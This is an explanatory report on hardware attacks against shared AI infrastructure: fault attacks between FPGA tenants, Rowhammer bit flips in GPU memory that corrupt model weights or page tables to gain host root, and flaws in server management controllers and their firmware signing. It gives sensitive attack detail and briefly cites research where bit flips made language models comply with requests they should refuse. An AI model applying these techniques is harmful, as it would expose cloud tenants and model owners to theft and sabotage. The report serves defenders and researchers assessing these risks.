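AWS set 20 December 2025 as the retirement date for F1, so these numbers describe machines that customers can no longer rent. F2 has different servers but still comes in sizes with one or two FPGAs, so several customers may share a server. Two F1 customers could share a storage drive and slow each other's access to it, but AWS lists a separate drive for every F2 FPGA, so that route between customers seems to be closed. New measurements on F2 would be needed to show whether the PCIe links still leak, and how fast. A customer who rented all eight FPGAs on an F1 server had no other customers on it, and the same is probably true of F2's largest size.

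### Screening circuits before loading them

Because the provider generates the bitstream, it can inspect a design before loading it and refuse to load it. According to Giechaskiel and colleagues, Amazon's checks on F1 rejected loops of logic with no storage element, such as plain ring oscillators.

An attacker can get around this rule by adding a storage element to each loop, as Luo and colleagues did, but this weakens the attack. In Rakin and colleagues' tests, plain oscillators caused a fault in 84.84% of attempts and the modified ones in 58.91%. The modified oscillators also needed 63 faults to lower YOLOv2's score to 0.14, while the plain ones lowered it to 0.06 with 30.

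Other disguised circuits contain no suspicious loop. Alrahis and colleagues describe attacks built from modified encryption circuits, which use a lot of power in normal operation. Attackers can mix these with harmless circuits in the same design. A provider can't simply ban encryption circuits, because many customers have legitimate uses for them.

MaliGNNoma, Alrahis and colleagues' classifier, learns from examples rather than following fixed rules. It converts the netlist into a graph of signals and operations, linked by their dependencies. A graph neural network then labels the whole design malicious or benign. A second program marks the part of the circuit that most influenced the label, so that an engineer can check it. Each classification takes about 0.05 seconds.

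The researchers built 115 netlists, 68 malicious and 47 benign, and confirmed on a ZCU102 board that the malicious ones caused faults in neighbouring regions. They trained the classifier on all but one netlist, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every netlist. It made two mistakes, missing one disguised oscillator and flagging one harmless encryption circuit. Alrahis and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.24% and a precision (the share of flagged designs that are malicious) of 97.88%, though their counts for each type of design imply a precision of 98.5%. Five earlier tools would have scored between 66.9% and 86.1%, even if each caught every attack its makers say it can.

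A provider would probably get worse results in practice. Many of the malicious netlists appear to be versions of the same few designs, so the classifier had usually been trained on a close relative of the circuit being tested, and the results are weak evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of attack. Malicious designs would also be much rarer than in the test. If 10 of every 10,000 submitted designs were malicious and the classifier still flagged one benign design in 47, it would raise more than 200 false alarms for about ten real detections. Engineers could review that many with the help of the marked circuits, but the provider couldn't reject every flagged design automatically.

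MaliGNNoma is designed to detect only circuits that cause faults. Alrahis and colleagues leave sensing circuits to other methods, such as checks on signal timing. They recommend screening as one layer of defence, along with physical separation and monitoring while the chip runs. Monitoring is difficult, however. Rakin and colleagues found that YOLOv2's normal operation disturbed the voltage at least as much as their attack did.

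Screening also requires the provider to read the customer's design, since a properly encrypted bitstream looks like random data. A company that considers its circuit a trade secret must therefore trust the provider with it. No circuit check would have stopped the leaks between F1 machines, because Giechaskiel and colleagues created their covert channel with an unmodified example design that Amazon supplies.

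## Bit flips in GPU memory

On some cards, a GPU tenant can damage a neighbour's weights with ordinary reads of its own memory, although it can't change the chip's circuits as an FPGA tenant can. The cause is Rowhammer, a weakness studied in CPU memory for more than a decade. Researchers first demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card in 2025. Within about a year, four further attacks went beyond damaging weights and took over the host.

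### From a memory cell to a flipped bit

A GPU's main memory, like a CPU's, is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and tens of thousands of rows form a bank. To read any part of a row, the memory must activate the whole row, which copies it into the bank's only buffer. Reading from another row in the same bank replaces the buffer's contents, so reading the first row again requires reactivating it.

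Charge leaks out of the capacitors, so the memory regularly refreshes every row by restoring its charge. Activating a row makes cells in nearby rows leak a little faster. Normally, the next refresh comes before any cell has lost too much charge. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can change its value.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured how often a memory row must be activated to flip bits in nearby rows on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations within that time.

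Ordinary access rules can't prevent this, because the attacker reads only addresses that belong to it. Memory makers therefore build a defence called target row refresh into the chip. The chip detects rows with unusually many activations and gives their neighbours, the likely victims, an extra refresh. But it can track only a few rows at a time. Lin and colleagues saw flips on the A6000 only when they activated at least 17 rows in turn, which suggests that its memory tracks 16 per bank. The additional rows are decoys that fill the tracker, so the chip misses the row that causes the flips. Researchers had already used decoys to defeat the same defence in CPU memory.

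### Why GPUs were harder to attack than CPUs

An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows. NVIDIA keeps that layout secret, and even administrators cannot see physical addresses on its GPUs. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout by timing memory reads, since switching between two rows of one bank takes slightly longer than reading from two banks. This took about four hours per bank, but the layout stayed the same after a restart, so an attacker would need to do it only once.

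Speed was the bigger obstacle to flipping bits. Memory access takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, compared with about 60 on a CPU. A simple program on the A6000 made roughly 100,000 row activations in 32 milliseconds. That is fewer than 6,000 for each of the 17 rows, about half the number needed to flip a bit in the weakest cell.

GPUs make up for slow memory by handling many requests at once, which an attacker can exploit. GPUHammer sent requests in parallel, timed to fit around the refreshes, and reached about 393,000 activations per refresh period. With 24 rows in the pattern, each row got about 16,000 activations, only a little above the threshold, which explains why 30 hours of testing on each of four banks produced just eight flips.

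The next large increase came from directing a smaller share of activations at decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks activated every row in the pattern about equally often. Attackers on CPUs favoured the row next to the victim, but GPUs merge many repeated requests for one row into a single activation, which cancels the advantage. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found conditions in which the GPU doesn't merge these requests. They also found that the built-in defence is triggered much less often than researchers had assumed. Their attack activates the rows next to the victim up to 110,000 times per refresh period, nearly nine times the threshold.

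### One flipped bit in a model's weights

How much a flip harms a model depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number f. For all but the smallest and largest values of e, the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary, and f = 0. If the first of those five bits flips, e becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times its proper value. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, and the model will probably work as before.

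Most weights in a neural network are between −2 and 2, and all of these have a 0 in that top exponent position. A network multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum.

Lin and colleagues tested this with GPUHammer on five image classifiers, using four of their eight flips. Two of the four landed on the top exponent bit and ruined every model. In the worst case, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing among its 1,000 categories. The other two flips landed on fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

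These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with a different weight stored in the weak cell each time. An attacker would need fewer, since eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by an average of more than 99% of its original value. The flips had little effect on models with 32-bit weights, because no flip hit the top exponent bit of that format. The researchers expect that testing more banks would reveal a flip in that bit.

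The attack also relied on favourable conditions. Attacker and victim took turns on one GPU, ECC was off, and a popular memory manager immediately reassigned the attacker's freed memory to the victim, so the attacker could choose where the victim's weights were stored. A classifier that suddenly does no better than chance is also easy to notice. A subtler change could be worse. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which bit flips made language models comply with requests they should refuse.

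### Five attacks compared

Three of the five attacks come from one group at the University of Toronto. Two other teams published GDDRHammer and GeForge in spring 2026. All five attacks succeeded on cards with GDDR6, a type of memory whose chips sit around the GPU on the board. The flips per gigabyte in the table come from Lin and colleagues' comparison in *GPUThor* and were all counted with ECC off.

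| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte | Result | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of five image classifiers | Off | Not relevant, since the attack stays in GPU memory |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 and other GDDR6 cards | 758 on the A6000 | Read and wrote GPU and host memory | Off | Off |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 on the A6000 | The same, ending with root on the host | Off | Off |
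| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Read and wrote all GPU memory, then got root on the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768; 75,024; 377,552; 114,488 | Crashed the GPU and got root on the host | On for the crashes and for root on the A6000 | On for one way to root, off for the other |

GDDRHammer got more flips than the other early attacks by activating rows on both sides of the victim row. According to Tom's Hardware, the team tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, so the A6000 in the Toronto laboratory was not an isolated case. GeForge caused 1,171 flips in total on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. Its designers meant it to favour the rows next to the victim, as GPUThor later did, but Lin and colleagues suspect that the GPU merged most of the extra requests.

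When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. With ECC off, getting root through the A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. News reports often say that GPUThor causes up to 23,500 times as many flips, but that figure compares its result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's on the A6000, and the A5000 is a much weaker card.

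### From a page table to all of the GPU's memory

Damaging a model's weights is a crude use of a bit flip. The four attacks of 2026 all target page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each entry gives the location of one block of memory, called a page. The GPU checks every access against these tables, which keeps one program out of another's memory. But the tables are stored in the GPU's memory, so their bits can flip too.

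The attacker first gets the driver to place one of the attacker's page tables in a memory row with a known weak cell. A bit flip in that cell changes the physical address stored in a table entry, so a virtual address that led to the attacker's data now leads elsewhere. If the new location holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table with ordinary writes and point its entries at any page on the GPU, including other users' pages, without further flips.

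The hard part for an attacker is getting page tables next to memory rows that the attacker can activate. NVIDIA's driver first puts the tables in an area far from users' data, where this isn't possible. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found that once this area is full, the driver places new tables among ordinary data. They could tell when this happened because some of their own memory requests took longer.

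They then used this access to steal secret keys from another program that was using cuPQC, an NVIDIA cryptography library, and to copy weights from a language model. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The classifiers' weights were intact, so an owner who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

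Bit flips that give an attacker control of the page tables pose a far greater risk of model theft than timing leaks between tenants on one server, because the attacker can then read the weights directly.

### From the GPU to the host

A page table entry also has a field that indicates whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the server's main memory. An attacker who can edit entries can change this field too, and the GPU will then read or write main memory for the attacker. GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page tables and GeForge corrupts the level above it, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Wan's *GeForge* shows that a single well-placed flip is enough for this.

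Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, because it would otherwise restrict the GPU's access to main memory. Schneier notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. The Toronto researchers say it is also off by default on many systems running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU is on, because the GPU and its driver communicate through shared main memory that the IOMMU must let the GPU write to. The driver, which has the kernel's privileges, uses certain values in this memory without checking them properly. An attacker who controls the GPU can change those values so that the driver writes outside its own data and into the rest of the kernel. In the researchers' test, this gave an ordinary user's program root access on the host.

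The IOMMU worked as designed in this attack, since the GPU wrote only to permitted memory. It controls where a device may write but not what it writes, so the driver has to check the contents. Stricter checks in NVIDIA's driver could probably block this attack path, but they would not stop the bit flips or protect other users' data on the GPU.

GPUBreach also doesn't need a second tenant. Any program with permission to use the GPU could take over the machine, including a package that an engineer downloads for a training job.

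### How many flips ECC can handle

Until GPUThor, switching on ECC stopped all of these attacks. A simplified ECC might store every bit as four copies, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a 0 flips, the result is 0001, which the ECC can correct to 0000. If two flip, the result is 0011, which is equally close to 0000 and 1111, so the ECC can detect the error but not correct it. If three flip, the result is 0111, and the ECC changes it to 1111, flipping the last correct copy and reporting a successful repair.

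Real ECC needs far fewer extra bits because it protects bits in groups, but the same arithmetic applies. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, so the memory can repair one flip and detect two, but three flips may look like a single flip in a different valid pattern.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the design of its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that the A6000 uses one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. A standard error-correcting code needs nine extra bits for 16 bytes, one more than a byte holds, so the actual design probably differs in some detail.

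ECC held until 2026 mainly because flips were too rare for two to fall in the same 16-byte group. If N flips land at random among M groups, about N²/2M groups will get two. The four banks that Lin and colleagues tested on the A6000 contain about 33.6 million groups. With ECC off, GPUThor caused 57,247 flips there, which should give about 49 double flips, and the researchers found 53. GPUHammer's method caused 22 flips on the same card, so the chance of a double flip would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Because the number of flips is squared, an attack that causes ten times as many flips should cause about a hundred times as many double flips, which ECC can't repair.

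With ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across all four cards. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

### What GPUThor did with ECC on

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, which was in their own laboratory. The other three cards were in cloud machines whose provider did not give customers that option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gave root on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers obtained that result only on the A6000.

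On that card, hammering four banks for about a day each caused a total of 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple bit flip that ECC silently miscorrected. The detected errors are enough to disrupt a service, because each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the GPU, and they came about once an hour. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, a figure from a study of cloud servers, the machine would be down for about 5.5 hours a day.

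Detected errors also use up the card's spare memory. After each one, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in a bank marks the card as defective and eligible for a free replacement. On the A6000, the attack reached that point in 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could use it to claim a new card from NVIDIA.

An attacker can get root in two ways. The silent triple flip is the simpler one, because the GPU keeps running with a corrupted page table and the attacker can continue as in GPUBreach. This worked with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled.

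The second way uses a double flip. ECC detects it, but the GPU doesn't stop its programs until about 10 milliseconds later, and in the meantime they can use the corrupted entry. With the IOMMU off, the attacker needs less than one millisecond to give its own process root on the host, and the process keeps root after the GPU crashes. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew where the kernel stores the process's privileges, which can be found by other methods. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in usable positions.

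ECC still made the attack much slower. With ECC on, finding suitable flips took about four days, and the takeover then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about one minute. Renting a card with ECC on for an afternoon may therefore not give a tenant enough time, but a week probably would.

The evidence is weakest for a machine with both protections on, because success there depended on one triple flip in one card. The researchers tested only four of the card's 384 banks, about 1%, so it may well have other triple flips. Another A6000 could have more or fewer. The researchers also assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, which makes it easier to predict where the driver will put page tables. They have not shown a takeover with ECC on while other tenants are using the same card.

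### Cards that have withstood the attacks

Large models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. None of the five attacks has flipped a bit on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor failed on an A30 with HBM2.

GPUThor also failed on several cards without HBM, including NVIDIA's L4, L40 and RTX 4090, and workstation cards from the Ada generation, the one after the A6000's. It found no flips on the A10 or a laptop version of the RTX 3080, although both use GDDR6 and belong to the same generation as the A6000. Memory type is therefore not a reliable guide to which cards are safe. Tom's Hardware reports that the spring 2026 attacks also failed on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory.

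These failures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the successes. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte of memory on each card that withstood GPUThor, and they think getting past a different built-in defence may only require a different pattern. The A6000 also looked fairly robust in 2025, with eight flips in four banks, before a better pattern produced tens of thousands.

HBM chips are also susceptible to bit flips. According to Lin and colleagues in *GPUHammer*, researchers who tested HBM2 chips directly, with laboratory equipment in place of a GPU, caused flips after about 20,000 activations. GPUThor's activation rate on GDDR6 is more than five times that. An attacker would still have to reach a similar rate on an HBM card and get past its built-in defence, and nobody in these studies has done so.

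Some of the newer cards also have ECC inside the memory chips. It repairs single flips before anyone can see them, which makes attacks harder to develop but may also hide how vulnerable a card is. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can often confine an error to the program that triggered it, so one tenant's double flips shouldn't crash other tenants' work. But this depends on detecting the error. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip could still lead to root access on an A100, though someone would first have to find a way to cause flips there.

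The risk also depends on how tenants share the GPU. MIG gives each tenant separate memory channels, and confidential computing reserves whole GPUs for one customer. Both keep the attacker's rows and the victim's data in different banks, so an attacker can't hammer a neighbour's weights directly. Neither stops a tenant from flipping bits in its own page tables, but none of the Toronto studies tested such an attack on a partitioned GPU.

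### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of ECC

NVIDIA first responded in July 2025 by recommending ECC. It said in a notice that the risk depends on the memory chip, the platform and the system's settings (The Hacker News, 2025). According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA told owners of workstation and data-centre GPUs from six generations, Volta to Blackwell, to make sure system-level ECC was on. Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips use it automatically.

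Enabling ECC was sound advice against GPUHammer, but it reduces speed and usable memory on GDDR6 cards, which have no separate storage for the extra bits. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues measured a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth, and machine learning programs ran between 3% and 10% slower. ECC also takes up about 6% of the memory, or roughly three of the card's 48 gigabytes, so a model that only just fits without ECC might not fit with it.

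These costs help explain why owners leave ECC off. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The researchers reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. They also told Google, which paid them a $600 reward.

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before GPUThor appeared. OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computers for research, passed the guidance on to the sites in its network. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. It also tells owners to watch for memory errors and review how users share GPUs. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete remedy and that a driver update can't fully fix a hardware weakness. GPUThor has no CVE number, so scanners may miss affected cards.

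According to the guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the path to the host. On the published evidence, the IOMMU blocks the attack that uses double flips but not the one that uses a silent triple flip. Turning on both protections is still worthwhile, because the attacker then has to rely on the rarest kind of flip.

Lin and colleagues reply that ECC is an insecure defence and that a full solution has to come from new hardware. One option is a stronger code, such as Chipkill, which can repair the failure of an entire memory chip but takes more space and bandwidth. Another is to count each row's activations and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. This method doesn't depend on a small tracker that decoys can fill, and the standard for DDR5, the current generation of CPU memory, already includes such counters. Neither option helps with cards already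 in use. The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing one of those GPUs between tenants who don't trust each other, and that they planned to release their attack code on 15 November 2026.

Cloud customers can't always follow NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC. The company that rented the researchers three of their four cards didn't let them do so. A customer in that position can ask the provider to turn it on or rent a card on which nobody has yet caused bit flips.

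## Management controllers and firmware

An attacker who gets root on a server, through a container escape or bit flips in its GPU, usually loses that access when the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. To keep access, the attacker can change firmware that a reinstallation doesn't touch. The best-documented target is the baseboard management controller (BMC), because it controls the whole server.

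### A second computer on the board

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage chip and user accounts, and usually runs a small version of Linux. *Lights Out* explains that the BMC runs on auxiliary power, which the board supplies whenever the server is plugged in. The BMC therefore answers on the network before the server has started and after it has shut down, and only cutting the mains power stops it. HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented the study in August 2026.

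Large data centres depend on BMCs because staff can't walk to every machine that crashes. An administrator who logs in to a BMC can see the server's screen, use its keyboard and boot it from a disk image stored elsewhere. Most BMCs accept commands through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a protocol whose login method dates from 2004. Many also accept them through Redfish, a newer web-based standard.

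Some boards give the BMC its own network port, which the operator can connect to a separate management network. On others, the BMC shares the server's port, where the only firewall rules are those written for the server. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* explains how sharing a port puts BMCs on the internet by accident. After a reset or an error in its settings, a BMC may request a new address on whatever network the shared port is connected to.

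### How the host and the BMC control each other

The host's operating system can send commands to the BMC over KCS, an internal channel that requires no password. On OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, these commands run with administrator rights because there is no login session to check, so anyone with root on the host can create a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware. HPE's servers have a similar channel.

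Attackers can also get in through the BMC's chip. ASPEED, whose chips are common in BMCs, shipped several generations with hardware links that let the host read and write all of the BMC's memory. Researchers published this weakness, named Pantsdown, in 2019. Firmware can switch the links off, but Moore found that affected chips continued to ship for years.

These paths matter most on bare-metal servers, where every tenant has root on the host by design. According to Moore, bare-metal providers disable the internal channel for this reason. But a tenant may still be able to reach the BMC through the provider's own software. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program for setting up bare-metal servers, that let a user with permission to deploy a server send raw commands to its BMC.

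The BMC is also designed to control its host server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's attack team used this control. The team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use, found 18 vulnerabilities, and built nine working attacks. Moore dates the work to 2023 in his list of earlier research.

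The team used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings and get into the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of the software that starts the operating system, was off on that server. The team then showed that turning it on would have added little protection, because the BMC could turn it off again by writing directly to the chip that stores the start-up settings.

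Most of these methods require restarting the server, which would interrupt a training job and might attract attention. Reading the host's memory from the BMC would not require a restart. In 2019, researchers used this ability on an HPE server locked by NotPetya, a destructive program, to recover the program's encryption keys.

An attacker could use the same method to look for passwords or weights in main memory. Moore describes full access to the host's memory from HPE's BMCs, but calls access from ASPEED chips tricky and still in progress. The IOMMU can restrict a BMC's memory access as it does a GPU's, although Moore lists ways for a BMC to turn the IOMMU off during start-up.

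### Why a reinstallation leaves the BMC untouched

The BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on its own storage chip, which the host never writes to during normal use. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the host's disks therefore leaves the BMC unchanged. On a rented bare-metal server, a change that one tenant makes to the BMC can still be there when the next tenant uses the machine.

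The firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether changes to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) remain when the server passes to another customer in its 2019 study Cloudborne. It rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware, added a BMC account and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the changed firmware was still there. IBM then began rewriting the BMC firmware on every server before passing it to another customer.

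Rewriting the firmware is the right response, but the BMC normally updates itself and reports its own version, and a malicious BMC can fake both. The iLOBleed implant, which the security company Amnpardaz found on HPE servers in 2021, simulated firmware upgrades and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command. According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, the attackers used a flaw that HP had fixed four years earlier, but the servers' owners hadn't installed the fix.

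To be sure of removing such an implant, the provider has to rewrite the storage chip or check its contents without relying on the BMC's firmware. Measured boot and attestation are meant to let the provider do that check remotely.

### A login that gives away the password

An outsider needs a BMC account or a flaw in the login, and IPMI 2.0 makes the account easier to get than it should be. When someone asks to log in under a valid username, the BMC replies with

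v = HMAC(password, session values)

before the person has proved anything. HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key, here the password, with other data. The person asking already knows the session values, and can therefore compute v for one guessed password after another until the result matches. All the guessing takes place on the attacker's own computers, so the BMC sees no failed logins and can't lock the account.

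Researchers reported this weakness (CVE-2013-4786) in 2013. No patch can remove it, because the IPMI 2.0 specification requires the reply. This requirement also means the BMC has to store each password in a recoverable form. An intruder who controls one BMC can read its passwords and, if the operator used the same password for the whole cluster, log in to every other server.

How easily an attacker can recover a password from the hash in the reply depends on the password. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a study by Lava, an Israeli security company. Newer Supermicro servers, which are common in GPU clouds, ship with a random password of exactly ten capital letters. There are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, such passwords, and Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Lava's server took 32 seconds to crack each of HPE's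 eight-character factory passwords.

At the same speed, a password of twelve random capital letters would take about 28 days to crack, and one of ten characters that mix capitals, small letters and digits would take about eight months. Neither gives a comfortable margin when the attacker may have taken over a GPU cluster. A random password of 20 characters, the longest that IPMI 2.0 allows, would take too long to crack.

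Lava found 36,872 servers answering IPMI on the public internet in May 2026, of which 24,650 released a password-derived value. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that Lava could recover more than 30% of those passwords using common word lists and factory password formats. Two of the servers belonged to a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU machines, and both still had their factory passwords. Lava went no further and told the company the same day. The company then closed the access. Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible and said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware.

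An unusual username also helps, because the BMC replies with a usable value only for accounts that exist, and Moore recommends one for every device. But NVIDIA's team found that in the AMI firmware, the time the BMC took to reject a username revealed how many of its first letters were correct, so an attacker could work out a valid username letter by letter. AMI has since patched the flaws the team reported, though operators still have to install the update.

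### Moore's count of exposed controllers

Moore's study covers more kinds of device and more ways to gain access to them than Lava's does. He collected 170,869 addresses from the search engine Shodan and sent each a set of harmless requests. Of the 126,151 that answered, he classed 83,659 as BMCs and 27,796 as decoys. The rest were mostly related devices, such as remote power switches, or machines he couldn't identify.

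Recognising decoys takes some judgement. One of Moore's nine tests counts a machine's open network ports, since a real device rarely has twelve or more. He first tried a limit of ten, but that excluded real BMCs. Oligo's count of open Ray clusters also included decoys, but Oligo did not say how many, so Moore's figures are easier to interpret.

Of the 40,634 machines that answered IPMI, 59.4% (24,129) released a password-derived value before login, 18.7% accepted a login with no username, and 1.7% completed a login with no password. These groups may overlap. Operators can disable the last two behaviours but not the first. Moore's count of 24,129 is close to Lava's 24,650, but both used Shodan to find machines, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

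A second set of counts, with slightly different totals, compares the internet with the internal networks of runZero's customers.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Release a password-derived value | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Open without a credential, through flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
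| Open without a credential, with the study's new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Moore concludes that internal networks are worse, and thinks the machines still on the internet are those that have survived years of attacks. Decoys explain part of the difference, since they are counted in the internet total and the internal networks have none. Excluding them would raise the share of internet devices open through the new flaws to about 29%, the same as inside. The share releasing password-derived values would rise only to about 24%, still half the internal figure, so his conclusion holds for that weakness.

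In his other talk that week, Moore said that the share of easily exploited devices had risen from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. Those figures start higher because they include devices with default and weak passwords.

The study also shows how long factory settings last. Moore recovered the original factory password on 694 working HPE servers in 84 organisations. Of those, 269 had the last firmware that HPE released for their model, so someone had kept them up to date but never changed the password. He recovered almost no factory passwords on newer HPE models, but he tried only eight-digit passwords, and those on newer models can include letters. Lava's 32-second result suggests that a wider search would find more.

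### How quickly AI models found new flaws

Moore obtained 282 versions of firmware from 40 makers and had AI models unpack them, translate the machine code into a readable form, and look for errors. The models then tried to disprove each suspected flaw. The flaws they could not disprove were tested in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and in some cases on one of nine physical servers. The work used 38 billion tokens in about a month, most of them text that the models reread.

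The result was 123 confirmed findings, of which Moore rated 23 critical or high. Most require a valid account, but four chains of flaws, in products from three makers, give administrator rights to an attacker without one. According to Moore's slides, it is hard to get from there to the BMC's firmware and harder still to reach the host. Kerner reports, however, that several of the flaws led to code execution on the host.

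One of the most far-reaching flaws is in OpenBMC. A login request with an invalid privilege level makes the BMC check the attacker's answer against a default key in OpenBMC's public code instead of the user's password. Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, and machines at Google and other large cloud companies use OpenBMC, although some of these companies may have changed the code. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed the OpenBMC flaws for runZero on 15 September.

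The speed is striking because, by Moore's account, researchers had published only one flaw in how BMCs carry out the IPMI protocol between 2013 and his study. Anyone could already get the code by downloading the updates, so the obstacle was probably the tedium of reading it, which AI models have largely removed.

The models haven't removed the need for an expert. Moore gave eight of them the same piece of HPE firmware, which had twelve known problems. Every model found the same six problems, but two of the others were each found by only one model. He also shows five suspected flaws that turned out to be wrong. Three had reached a draft report and two had gone to a manufacturer. Such mistakes matter less to an attacker than to a manufacturer, because an attacker loses little when an attack fails, while a false report takes up an engineer's time.

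Manufacturers fix these flaws more slowly than researchers find them. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families, from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI among others, and omits details of each flaw until the product's manufacturer has had time to respond. runZero has also released a free scanner that tests for many of the flaws and, according to Kerner, runs the login bypasses automatically. Both operators and attackers can use it to find vulnerable servers.

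### When a valid signature covers the wrong firmware

Manufacturers sign BMC firmware so that even an administrator can't install a malicious version. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains how Supermicro's BMCs check a new image. They read the public key from the firmware already installed, compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the signed parts of the new image, and use the key to confirm that Supermicro signed that hash. They find the signed parts using a table of addresses inside the new image.

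That last step is the error, because whoever supplies the image also supplies the table. Suppose Supermicro signs the hash of three parts, A, B and C, joined together. An attacker copies B to an unused part of the image, writes malicious code where B used to be, and edits the table to give B's new address. The BMC follows the table, hashes A, B and C, and gets the hash that Supermicro signed. It then installs the image, and at the next start it runs the malicious code at B's old address.

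NVIDIA's attack team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237. In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix that allowed only certain names and addresses in the table. But the BMC still found the table by searching the image for a marker and using the first match. Ivanov's company, Binarly, put a second table ahead of the real one. Its only entry had a permitted name and address and was large enough to cover all the signed content, which left room for malicious code elsewhere in the image. This bypass is CVE-2025-7937.

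Binarly then tested a newer board, the X13SEM-F, whose BMC has a hardware root of trust. Its table has a different format but the same weakness, now tracked as CVE-2025-6198. The researchers replaced 512 bytes of the BMC's kernel, installed the modified image, and confirmed through the board's debugging pins that the altered kernel ran.

The root of trust should have detected this when the BMC started, but it checked only the bootloader, the small program that loads the kernel, not the kernel itself. The board also accepted older firmware, so an attacker may be able to undo a later fix by reinstalling a vulnerable version.

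Binarly had earlier found test keys in Supermicro's firmware, and Supermicro replied that the hardware root of trust made them harmless. Binarly's chief executive told The Hacker News that the new flaw shows that reply was inaccurate. The demonstration shows that Supermicro was relying on a check that leaves out most of the firmware, but it doesn't settle whether the test keys are dangerous by themselves.

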